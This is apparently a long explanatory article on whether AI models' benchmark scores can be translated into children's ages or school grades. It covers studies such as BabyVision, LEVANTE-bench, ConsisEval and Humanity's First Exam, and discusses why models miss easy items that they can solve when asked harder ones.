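No child took the full set of 388 questions, so Gemini's 49.7% on it has no age equivalent. Only the result on the 20-question version supports placing Gemini between the ages of three and six. Readers of news reports that put the two results side by side could easily assume that the children and the adults took the same test.

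KidVis has a much smaller group of only three children. Their all doing well shows that some six-year-olds can do the tasks, but it is little evidence of how much six-year-olds vary. Because KidVis has just one age group, it also can't show at what age children typically score 67. GPT-5 did worse than these three children, but calling it a "four-year-old" would be a guess.

Both benchmarks compare models with children by average score. Counting Guttman errors, where a model fails an easier item and passes a harder one, would also require knowing how many children passed each question. Without that data, the results support a claim about the total score. They suggest that a model does worse on easier tasks than on harder ones only when compared with results on a different, harder test such as MMMU.

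### The three-year-old label as scores rose

By June 2026, the description of AI as having a toddler's eyesight applied to older models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led LLM Stats' ranking for BabyVision with 68.5%, almost 19 points more than Gemini 3 Pro Preview had scored in January and more than three times the score of January's best open model.

Kimi K2.6's higher score comes from the full set, for which there are results from adults but none from children, so it doesn't justify calling the model a "six-year-old". To update the age label, someone would have to give the new model the same 20 questions that the children answered.

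A higher total score also doesn't show which puzzles the newer models have learned to solve. Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on 1,400 extra puzzles collected in a similar way, and its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%. Its score on completing flat patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, but its score on connecting tangled lines fell from 12.3% to 3.5%. A child who spent a few weeks on puzzle books might improve more at some types than at others, but would be unlikely to get worse at following a line.

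Gemini did well on college-level questions while it was still failing half of these puzzles. If its successors master the puzzles too, they will match an educated adult on both, but will have acquired the abilities in a different order. On the six imaginary questions from the start of this topic, a model might begin with the pattern 000111, failing the three easy questions and passing the three hard ones. It might then learn two of the easy ones, giving 011111, and finally pass everything, giving 111111.

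The model's totals of three, five and six look like ordinary growth on a children's scale. The last pattern satisfies the cumulative assumption, since a respondent who passes every item can't fail an easier one. Someone who first tests the model at that stage can't tell that it learned the items in the opposite order from a child. But the ages assigned along the way would have been misleading, because the model never had the abilities of an ordinary eight-year-old.

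### Whether early abilities predict later ones

Some of children's later abilities build on earlier ones. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same is true of models. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, assigned the abilities to Piaget's stages of development, and gave the questions to 230 models with 11 different prompts.

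The models usually did worse on abilities from the earlier stages. The scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o1, show the pattern and some exceptions:

| Ability (% correct) | Piaget's stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See where one object ends and another begins | Infancy | 85.7 | 87.2 | 78.8 |
| Know that hidden objects still exist | Infancy | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
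| Work out what someone else can see | Middle childhood | 92.0 | 43.1 | 55.2 |
| Know that amounts stay the same when shapes change | Middle childhood | 88.9 | 70.0 | 78.4 |
| Work out what someone wants | Adolescence | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Reason about mechanical systems | Adolescence | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
| Use tools | Adolescence | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 both beat people at using tools and did much worse than people at keeping track of hidden objects. But not every model has the same order of strengths. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, scored 83.3% on working out what someone else can see and only 30.7% on working out what someone wants. Piaget's stages predict that order, but GPT-4o did better at working out what someone wants.

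The order of the abilities is open to question. Li and colleagues took it from Piaget's theory and related research, and had 20 online workers check the questions. They placed understanding what others want in the last stage, yet knowing that people can want different things is the easiest task on Wellman and Liu's theory-of-mind scale for children. If some of the "adolescent" questions would be easy for a preschooler, a model that passes them has skipped fewer steps than it appears to in the table.

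Li and colleagues then calculated how strongly each pair of abilities was correlated across the models. Three of the infant abilities, including knowledge of hidden objects, correlated only weakly with most of the later ones, as did three abilities from middle childhood. But several late abilities correlated strongly with each other. Li and colleagues conclude that in models, the early abilities don't support the later ones the way they typically do in people.

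In a second analysis, however, most of the 12 abilities, including early ones, did predict how well the same models scored on 26 public benchmarks. The main exceptions were seeing from another person's viewpoint and predicting how physical objects behave. Models that were good at the early abilities therefore tended to be good at other tasks too, even if they weren't especially good at the late abilities in Li's test.

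Neither correlation directly tests the cumulative assumption. A correlation shows whether models that do better than other models on one ability also do better on another. It doesn't show which ability any of them finds easier. Imagine two groups of three models:

| | Early ability (%) | Late ability (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models A, B and C | 30, 40, 50 | 80, 85, 90 | 1 |
| Models D, E and F | 90, 92, 94 | 50, 40, 50 | 0 |

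In the first group, scores on the early and late abilities are perfectly correlated, but every model does far better on the late one. In the second group, the scores are uncorrelated, but every model does better on the early ability, as a child would. The weak correlations are evidence about whether one ability helps another to develop. The differences in accuracy matter more when judging whether a model that passes hard items will also pass easier ones.

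Larger models didn't close these differences. Accuracy rose less with model size on seven of the nine abilities from the first two stages than on the late abilities. Larger models did worse than smaller ones at seeing from another viewpoint. Most of the 230 models were open models with 1 billion to 110 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so these trends may not describe later commercial models.

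Li and colleagues also checked whether correct answers meant that a model had the ability. They altered the pictures for 45 questions so that each question had the opposite answer. For example, lines that only appear to converge in the distance might really converge in the altered picture. Some of the largest and best models, including GPT-4o, did well on the original questions but scored below chance on the altered ones. They had apparently learned which answer usually goes with such a picture. Passing one version of an item is therefore weak evidence that a model can do the task, wherever the item falls in the order.

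Failures can also be misleading, because some models evidently had knowledge that they didn't use without a reminder. Accuracy rose by more than six percentage points when the prompt included a short description of the concept behind the question.

### Evidence that better models rank tasks as children do

A fair comparison needs children who took the same tasks as the models, and many more of them than three or 80. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026), in *LEVANTE-bench*, used answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 lived in Colombia, 339 in Germany and 188 in Canada. The children had given more than 300,000 answers on six tasks:

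- mathematics, from recognising numbers to fractions;
- vocabulary, by matching a word to one of four pictures;
- sentence understanding, also by matching pictures;
- theory of mind, with questions about the people in short stories;
- matrix reasoning, by choosing the missing piece of a pattern;
- mental rotation, by choosing which of two shapes is a turned copy and which is a mirror image.

Nineteen open models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) each answered every item at least ten times, with the options in a different order each time.

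After an initial period, the test matched items to each child's ability, so the children didn't all see the same items and simple percentages are misleading. A child who gets 60% of hard items right may be far ahead of one who gets 60% of easy items right. Tan and colleagues therefore used the Rasch model, or a closely related model, to estimate each child's ability and each item's difficulty. From these they calculated the child's chance of passing each item, including those the child never saw, and averaged these chances for each task.

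This is a more careful version of the credit that Terman gave for easier tests, because it counts each unseen item as a probability of passing instead of a full pass. It still assumes that answers to unseen items would follow the usual order, which is reasonable for children in the sample. Tan and colleagues didn't need this assumption for the models, which took every item.

When whole tasks were ranked by difficulty, those that were easier for children tended to be easier for models, and this pattern was stronger for larger and more accurate models. This runs against the idea that models become less like children as they improve. If the pattern held for more tasks, a reader could use children's results to guess roughly which tasks would be hard for a capable model.

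Even the commercial models agreed with children less than two groups of children agreed with each other. Tan and colleagues measured the agreement between children by repeatedly splitting them into random halves and comparing the halves. Most of the shortfall came from vocabulary, where the models were unusually good, and mental rotation, where they were unusually bad.

All 22 models scored close to chance (50%) on mental rotation. Tan and colleagues reworded the question in many ways for some of the smaller models, including adding hints about mirror images, but nothing reliably helped. Three models that other developers had trained specifically for spatial reasoning did no better. But some purpose-built vision systems can solve mental rotation problems.

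A correlation across six tasks also needs caution because one unusual task can change it a lot. Guessing may explain part of the trend. A model that guesses every answer scores about 50% on mental rotation and 25% on tasks with four options, so mental rotation looks like one of its best tasks. This false ranking disappears as models improve at the other tasks, so their agreement with children could rise even if their progress had little in common with children's.

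Tan and colleagues compared tasks for children aged five and older, whereas Li and colleagues included abilities that develop in infancy, so both results can be right. A model can do better on vocabulary than on matrix reasoning, as a schoolchild might, and still fail to track a ball hidden under a cup.

Within each task, the agreement was much weaker. Correlations between item difficulty for children and for models were mostly positive but small, and only slightly higher for larger models. On mental rotation, children found flat shapes easier than three-dimensional ones, while the models did relatively better on the three-dimensional ones. In the theory-of-mind stories, children's scores differed between questions about facts, emotions and false beliefs, but the models did about equally well on all three. The order of difficulty of the six tasks, though roughly the same for models and children,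 therefore does little to help predict which items a model will pass.

Tan and colleagues also compared wrong answers. Two respondents can miss the same question for different reasons, and their choice of wrong option is a clue. For each item, the researchers compared the share of children who chose each option with how often the model chose it over its repeated attempts. They used a measure called Kullback-Leibler divergence:

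D = sum over the options of d(k) × ln(d(k) / m(k))

Here d(k) is the share of children who choose option k, m(k) is the model's share, and D is zero if the two match exactly. Suppose 60% of children choose the right answer and 20%, 10% and 10% choose the three wrong ones. A model with shares of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10% for the same options has a divergence of 0.03. A model that is always right has a divergence of about 10, because it never makes the mistakes that 40% of the children make. That figure depends on the tiny number that the researchers substitute for the model's zero shares.

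The measure therefore captures similarity rather than skill. It is also quite rough with ten attempts per item, because a model that chooses a wrong option 5% of the time has a 60% chance of never choosing it in those attempts, and would then appear never to make that mistake.

On mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, small models made mistakes similar to those of less able children, who were often younger, while large models were more like abler children. This gives some support to comparing a small model with a younger child, because their mistakes are similar as well as their total scores. But on vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the similarity depended more on the particular model, and on mental rotation the models differed little.

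Small images may have put the models at a disadvantage. Tan and colleagues reduced every image to 512 by 512 pixels, while Wang and colleagues used images of at least 2,048 by 2,048. GPT-5 still scored well below the children on KidVis, so small images can't fully explain poor results on visual tasks.

### School mathematics by grade

School grades order items more directly, since a curriculum sets out what children learn each year. Tianwen Wei and colleagues used grades this way in *CMATH* (2023), a collection of about 1,700 word problems from Chinese workbooks and exams for the six grades of elementary school. They counted a model as passing a grade if it got at least 60% of that grade's problems right. GPT-4 was the only model to pass all six grades, and the others failed at different grades.

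On these problems, the accuracy of 2023 models generally fell as the grade rose, so "fourth-grade level" gave some indication of how a model did in lower grades. But a model can pass first grade with a score of 60%, which means missing four in ten of the easiest problems.

*MathCAMPS* (2024), by Shubhra Mishra, Gabriel Poesia and colleagues, divides the curriculum more finely, generating problems for 44 skills from the Common Core, a set of American school standards, from kindergarten to eighth grade. The researchers also tested saved copies of an open model, Pythia 12B, from different points in its training. In later work with the same benchmark, they found that models tended to acquire skills in an order that correlated with the school curriculum, even though the training text came in random order.

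On the mathematics task in LEVANTE-bench, children did relatively better than models on addition and on finding a missing number, and relatively worse on multiplication and fractions. Counting the objects in a picture was the hardest kind of question for the models, although children learn to count before they learn fractions.

"Relatively" matters because Tan and colleagues compared each group's score on a topic with that group's average for mathematics. In an invented example, children get 70% overall, 85% on addition and 45% on fractions, while a model gets 95% overall, 93% on addition and 97% on fractions. The model is relatively weak at addition, but it beats the children on both topics. Topic averages also can't show whether a model that solved a particular fraction problem would fail a simpler sum.

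These averages also cover all 22 models, most of them small. GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got every mathematics item in the comparison right. Their results therefore didn't rank the items by difficulty, and Tan and colleagues couldn't calculate a correlation with the children's results. A grade level based on a perfect score could only be "above the top grade", much like the result for Binet's pupil who passed every test for thirteen-year-olds.

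Grade levels are no longer much use for measuring the leading models on ordinary written school problems. They can still be useful for small models, such as those that run on a phone, which may solve second-grade problems but fail sixth-grade ones. A model's score on written problems doesn't show how well it handles pictures, so a good score on fractions doesn't mean it can count the apples in a primary school workbook.

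### Recent tasks for attentive adults

In the autumn of 2026, leading models still had large gaps in understanding everyday scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about photographs and short videos, such as whether a vehicle will fit between two parked cars or why a person has stopped running after a bus. The viewer has to infer each answer because it is never directly visible.

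Twenty human annotators got 93.1% right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 53.6%, despite its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead at 55.4% in a copy of the leaderboard from 22 October. The margins of error are about four points each, so the two models are effectively tied.

The models needed the pictures, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without them. An answer counted as correct only if it met every criterion for the question, but this strict marking did not cause the whole gap, because the annotators also answered in their own words under the same conditions.

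Guo and colleagues chose their questions in a way that favours people. They started with 3,466 questions and kept only those that passed three rounds of review, in which reviewers had to agree on the answer. Questions on which people disagree would lower the human score, but they had little chance of passing this review. As with the tasks that Binet kept for his scale, the regular human result is partly due to selection. Selection doesn't explain why the models did so badly on the remaining questions.

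Models have improved quickly here too. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30.0%, GPT-6 Sol got 31.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol got 46.6%. Letting models use tools to manipulate the pictures narrowed the gap with people further, but people still scored higher.

The annotators and the models may also share an order of difficulty. Both the annotators and GPT-6 Astra did best on questions about time and cause and worst on questions about social situations. The gap was smaller for the annotators (97.0% against 89.1%) than for the model (58.2% against 46.1%). Social questions were the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models.

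These scores can't be converted into ages, because Guo and colleagues wrote the questions for "any attentive adult" and had no groups of children to compare with the models. A ten-year-old might do as well as an adult on the question about the person who gives up on the bus, but much worse on the one about the parked cars, because they have never driven. To convert a score such as 55% into an age, researchers would first have to give the test to children of different ages.

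## When a model solves the harder question and misses the easier one

A model that solves an equation and then miscounts four blocks may be unable to count blocks, or it may have slipped. When the test is given only once, both failures produce the same response pattern, so a person-fit statistic can't distinguish them. A user can work around an unreliable skill by asking several times and comparing the answers, but asking again won't help if the model lacks the skill.

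### Telling a missing skill from an unreliable one

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A tester can use this by repeating the question. Suppose a model has the same chance p of being right on every attempt. Researchers then use two measures:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. In this invented example, two models answer the same two easy questions:

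| | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% | 6% |

Both models average 50% across the two questions on a single attempt. Model A lacks the skill to answer the second question, so three more attempts make no difference. Model B can answer both questions, but not reliably.

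Real models show both patterns. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to count one letter in each of 20 short paragraphs, with five attempts per paragraph. It was right at least once for only three paragraphs, which suggests that it could not do the task. The reasoning model o1 succeeded on all 20.

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), GPT-5 obeyed 96% of instructions about the number of words, but only 88% under a stricter measure that also required it to handle close variants of the same prompt. A smaller model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

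Repeating an item a few times may not be enough to show that a model lacks a skill. A model that succeeds on one attempt in five will still fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time.

A model can act consistently and still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) describes four models that repeatedly attempted 200 questions, 36 of which proved hard for them. In 61 cases, a model acted consistently on a hard question, and in 52 of those it got every run wrong. In another 69 cases, its actions varied from run to run, and in 27 of those it got at least one run right.

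Even a model that fails every time may have the skill, because the wording of the question can cause the same mistake on each attempt. Malek and colleagues took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few characters in each to make the answer obvious. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they can, because each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon.

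The models did well on the original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, often by repeating the reasoning from the originals. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles with the same logic but a new setting, such as football fans in place of chameleons. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. A tester should therefore ask an easy question in several wordings before deciding that a model lacks the skill.

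### Pairs in which the hard question contains the easy one

A model has no obvious reason to share children's order of difficulty. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* Their benchmark, ConsisEval, consists of pairs of questions in which the steps or knowledge needed for the easy question are only part of what the hard one needs:

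- Easy: John has two houses with three bedrooms each. How many bedrooms are there in total?
- Hard: John has two houses with three bedrooms each, and each bedroom has two windows. How many windows are there in total?

The natural way to get 12 windows is to first work out that there are six bedrooms. A model that answers "12" to the hard question and "5" to the easy one has apparently worked out the number of bedrooms correctly for the hard question but not for the easy one.

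ConsisEval has 298 such pairs in mathematics, 164 in programming and 270 in following instructions. In one instruction pair, the easy task is to write a children's riddle without commas, and the hard task also requires at least six sentences. The easy questions came from public benchmarks. GPT-4 drafted several harder versions of each, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected any errors.

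Yang and colleagues asked each model the two questions separately and repeated them to estimate its chance of answering each one correctly. From these chances they calculated the model's consistency score, its chance of getting the easy question right when it has got the hard one right:

consistency score = sum of P(easy) × P(hard) over all pairs / sum of P(hard) over all pairs

Here is the calculation for two imaginary pairs:

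| Pair | P(easy) | P(hard) | P(easy) × P(hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

The consistency score is 0.58 / 1.0 = 0.58, which is lower than the model's average accuracy on the easy questions, 1.4 / 2 = 0.70. This gap is a sign of inversion. It arises because most of the model's correct hard answers come from the second pair, where it is weak on the easy question. When the model has just solved a hard question, it is therefore less likely to solve the easy partner than an easy question chosen at random.

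If the model's chances of solving the two easy questions were swapped, its accuracy on them would still be 0.70, but its consistency score would rise to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82.

### Results on ConsisEval

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency score of the 19 models, at 92.2%. It scored 96.8% in mathematics, 91.8% in following instructions and 88.1% in programming. The programming score means that after solving a harder problem, the model would miss the easier problem paired with it about one time in eight.

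Every model's consistency score was at least as high as its accuracy on the easy questions, although Claude 3 Opus almost tied in mathematics (96.6% against 96.5%). Every model also got more easy questions right than hard ones in all three subjects. None of them therefore had an inverted profile overall. Four of the results in programming show how much a correct hard answer revealed about the easy question:

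| Model | Hard questions (%) | Easy questions (%) | Consistency score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 80.8 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 79.0 | 81.1 | 85.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.7 | 34.5 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.2 | 14.9 | 63.1 |

Llama 2 7B solved 15% of all the easy problems, but 63% of those whose harder partner it had solved. For GPT-4 Turbo, the second rate was less than three percentage points higher than the first.

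Models that were better at hard questions were usually more consistent too. In programming, the rank correlation between the two (Kendall's coefficient) was 0.801, which means that in about 90% of pairs of models, the model with the better score on hard questions also had the better consistency score.

Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because the consistency score is a weighted average of a model's chances on the easy questions. A model that gets nearly all of them right must have a high score. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues estimated the lowest and highest scores each model could have had, given its general ability. In programming, Llama 2 70B was more consistent for its level by this measure than the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Its score was 82% of the way from its lower limit to its upper limit, compared with 35% for GPT-4 Turbo.

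A model can have a consistency score above its easy accuracy and still do better on the harder question in every pair. Suppose its chances of success are 0.3 on the easy question and 0.5 on the hard one in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.9 in another. Its consistency score is 0.69 / 1.4 = 0.49, above its easy accuracy of 0.45. A more direct check would count the pairs in which the easy question has the higher chance of success. Yang and colleagues tried this but gave it up because pairs with similar chances needed too many repetitions.

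The score also doesn't distinguish skills a model lacks from skills it applies unreliably. One model might answer each easy question correctly 90% of the time, while another always answers the same nine out of ten correctly and always misses the tenth. If each model is equally likely to solve each hard question, both have a consistency score of 0.90, because the score is an average. The repeated answers to each question could distinguish the two models.

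Several of the mistakes the researchers examined look like slips. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 correctly worked out that it needed the time someone spent dancing on Tuesday, but then used Thursday's figure. In another, it reached the right answer but kept working because the question contained an unnecessary number.

Yang and colleagues compared these results with a human consistency score of 100%, which they assumed without testing any people. They acknowledge that carelessness would lower the human score, by an amount that varies from person to person. They also warn that models may have seen some of the public easy questions in training, which would make the models look more consistent than they are.

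### Errors on questions that people find easy

ConsisEval compares two related questions at a time. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families across a whole range of difficulty. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. They asked every question in 15 ways.

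The difficulty scale, calibrated in a survey, runs from 0 to 100 and gives the percentage of people expected to fail an item. Unscrambling "efe" into a word has a difficulty of 18, while a 16-letter anagram has a difficulty of 97. Because the scale reflects what people expected, it is a less direct measure than the pass rates Binet collected from children.

The models gave fewer correct answers as difficulty rose. The human order of difficulty therefore held on average, and a user could roughly guess which questions a model would get wrong. But the models also made mistakes on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of these correct in any subject, after an allowance for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones. In science, however, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

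Because of this pattern, giving a model only easy questions doesn't make its answers trustworthy. Zhou and colleagues found that the latest models in every family made errors in every range of difficulty. In a second survey, they asked people to judge whether the models' answers were correct. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy addition problems or to many of the anagrams, which are simple to check. In the other subjects, they accepted wrong answers too often, even when the question was easy.

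The study did not cover models that reason at length before answering or use tools such as calculators. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of examples of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples show that the problem persisted, but the researchers describe them as anecdotal, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures were.

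More recent work on mathematics uses measured human results. Park, Kim and Kim (2026) built *KCSAT-ML* from the Korean university entrance exam. For 339 of the problems, official statistics give the error rate among that year's examinees, who number in the hundreds of thousands. Models that had to answer without working through the problem mostly did very badly. With time to reason, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 87.6% of the problems, GPT-5.1 93.2%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 99.4%, missing only two.

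Park and colleagues found that models with almost the same total score could make different mistakes. One model might miss problems that most examinees also missed, while another solved the hardest problems and failed on easier ones. Some models also answered an easier problem correctly when they responded at once but got it wrong when they reasoned for longer.

Reasoning weakened the link between human difficulty and model accuracy. The examinees' error rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy across problems when the models answered without reasoning, and 18% when they reasoned. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a similar trend and suggests that human difficulty labels may become a worse guide to how hard a problem is for a model.

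Korean exam results can't show whether models fail at problems that everyone finds easy. The exam authority doesn't publish error rates for the simplest problems, and the "easy" group in KCSAT-ML includes problems that half the examinees got wrong.

On other tasks, the problems people find harder still tend to be harder for models. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. The correlation between human and model accuracy was 0.668. Human accuracy was 84.6% on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing, on problems that at least three quarters of them failed.

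A model's answers are usually much less stable on hard questions than on easy ones, though mistakes on easy questions attract attention because they are surprising. *SCORE* (2025) changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, and compared the answers. On the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, 85% of the answers stayed the same, compared with 29.6% on the hardest level.

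Some apparent failures on easy questions come from mistakes in the test. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a check of the questions and answer keys of popular benchmarks. On most of them, bad questions or wrong answer keys had caused more than half of the recorded errors. On one benchmark, the corrections reduced the average number of errors per model from 56.2 to 9.9. Almost every model still made real mistakes on almost every corrected benchmark.

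### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark designed to measure how reliably models answer simple questions. The name contrasts it with Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge. The new benchmark's 544 prompts form 136 families, each with one original question, called the seed, and three variations that use the same logic with different words, objects or layouts. In one question, the model must say how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

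The researchers tested 18 models. Under their strictest measure, family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of its four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

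With retries, however, the five best models solved every family at least once. This suggests that they had the skills but used them unreliably. The evidence is weaker for questions with few plausible answers. A model that is counting mugs, narrows the count to three, four or five and then guesses will be right at least once in four attempts about 80% of the time.

The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra also imply that its mistakes clustered in a small number of families. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If every answer had carried the same independent 2.2% risk of error, the chance of 16 correct answers in a row would be 0.978^16, or about 70%. The actual figure was 92.4%. Roughly ten of the 136 families would account for nearly all the mistakes, and the model would have been wrong about three times in ten in those families. The 2.2% average therefore understates its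 error rate in those families and overstates it in the rest.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% to miscounting objects. Since 316 of the 544 prompts include a picture, these prompts produced at least about twice as many errors each as the text-only ones. More time to reason helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. Older models had shown similar weaknesses on BabyVision's line-tracing and block-counting puzzles.

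Small error rates matter when a model works through many steps without supervision. If each step has an independent 97% chance of success, a 23-step task will contain at least one error more often than not.

### How DeepMind chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate question four times on five models from the spring of 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it as a seed only if at least one answer was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that it was simple, that people could answer it without special knowledge, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

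This is a sensible way to find weak spots, but nobody can use the scores to estimate how often models fail at simple questions in general. Suppose the researchers had started with 10,000 simple questions and the five models had made mistakes on 200 of them. The exam would contain only those 200, so a model's score wouldn't measure how it does on the other 9,800.

A question could pass the filter even if no model had a serious weakness. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of success on every attempt, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts, and one error was enough for the question to qualify. Its inclusion in the exam therefore doesn't show that any model lacks the skill. When the same models try such a question again, they will usually get it right.

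Scores on the exam are more useful for comparing models with each other, since they all face the same questions. But the five models used in the selection are at some disadvantage, because their mistakes helped determine which questions remained.

### Careless mistakes by people

People also fail at things they can do. A bookkeeper who can add will occasionally copy a number wrongly. A fair test therefore compares a model's error rate with people's error rate on the same questions.

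Four people attempted each seed question for Humanity's First Exam, and Faisal reports that they averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored 96% to 98%, beating the human raters on questions chosen because models had failed them. The selection also favoured people, because the researchers kept a seed only if at least three of the four raters got it right. If the 90.8% refers to the seeds they kept, more than a third of these "simple" questions were each missed by at least one rater.

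The human figure of 90.8% is for single answers, so it can't be compared with the models' 85.8%, which requires 16 correct answers in a row. If people had an independent 90.8% chance of getting each answer right, they would complete only about 21% of the families. The real figure would probably be higher, because people's mistakes are likely to cluster too. Some raters may have misread a picture that they would misread again, while others may have hurried. Only repeated attempts could distinguish the two kinds of mistake, as with models.

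*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people short everyday reasoning problems, such as whether a bowl of soup gets colder in a certain situation, and showed them the problems twice. Accuracy was relatively low, so the paper checked whether people repeated the same mistakes or made errors at random. Their second answers did not always match their first. In 15 of 22 types of problem, the answers of a small open model, gemma-4-12b, correlated with individual participants' answers as closely as the participants' first and second answers correlated with each other.

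## Why training does not reproduce the order of childhood

Outsiders can rarely trace a commercial model's mistakes back to its training, because companies seldom publish the training data. Bhatia (2026) avoided this problem in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* by training a small model from scratch only on solutions to a sliding-tile puzzle.

### A model that solves only scrambled puzzles

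The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles and one empty square in a four-by-four frame. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia had an ordinary program solve a million random starting boards and wrote each solution as a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop at the end. The model learned to predict the next symbol, so predicting well meant choosing good moves.

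The model failed on only two of the 3,000 test boards, and on 2,996 it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from the solution. It made a few needless moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that could not move. It also lost on a board that was already solved, where it only had to end the game.

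The cause is the training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards have a roughly 72% chance of including none of these easy ones. The model plays almost perfectly on the kinds of board that were plentiful in training, but its accuracy falls sharply on the easier ones. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%, so these failures aren't slips.

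A child who can unscramble the whole puzzle can also finish one that somebody else has nearly solved. The model could do the hard task but failed when it started one move from the end, even though every solution in its training data passed through such a board. The data therefore contained a million examples of the right last move, but that move always came after a long list of other moves, never straight after the starting board.

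A chatbot's training text, by contrast, includes plenty of counting and simple sums. Bhatia's model shows that training data can produce an inverted profile, but not that this caused any particular mistake by a commercial model. The evidence about what causes those mistakes is less direct.

### Lessons in no particular order

Schools teach fractions years after counting. A language model's training run can include both nursery rhymes and graduate textbooks in random order, so the model does not necessarily learn the easier material first.

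In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model, each from a different random starting point, on Wikipedia articles. They tested the models on 96 language skills every 100 training steps. In most tests, a model passed an item if it gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one.

The skills improved at the same time. Even those that the models mastered last began to improve in the first few hundred steps, so no skill had to be mastered before another could begin to improve. This fits the idea that models don't learn skills on a fixed schedule.

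The models still finished learning the skills in similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of models. Evanson and colleagues compared three of the skills with the speech of 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years. The children produced simple sentences first, then questions with words such as "what", then relative clauses, as in "the boy that I saw sang". Of the 48 models, 46 learned the matching skills in the same order. Three skills can come in six orders, so about eight models would have matched the children by chance.

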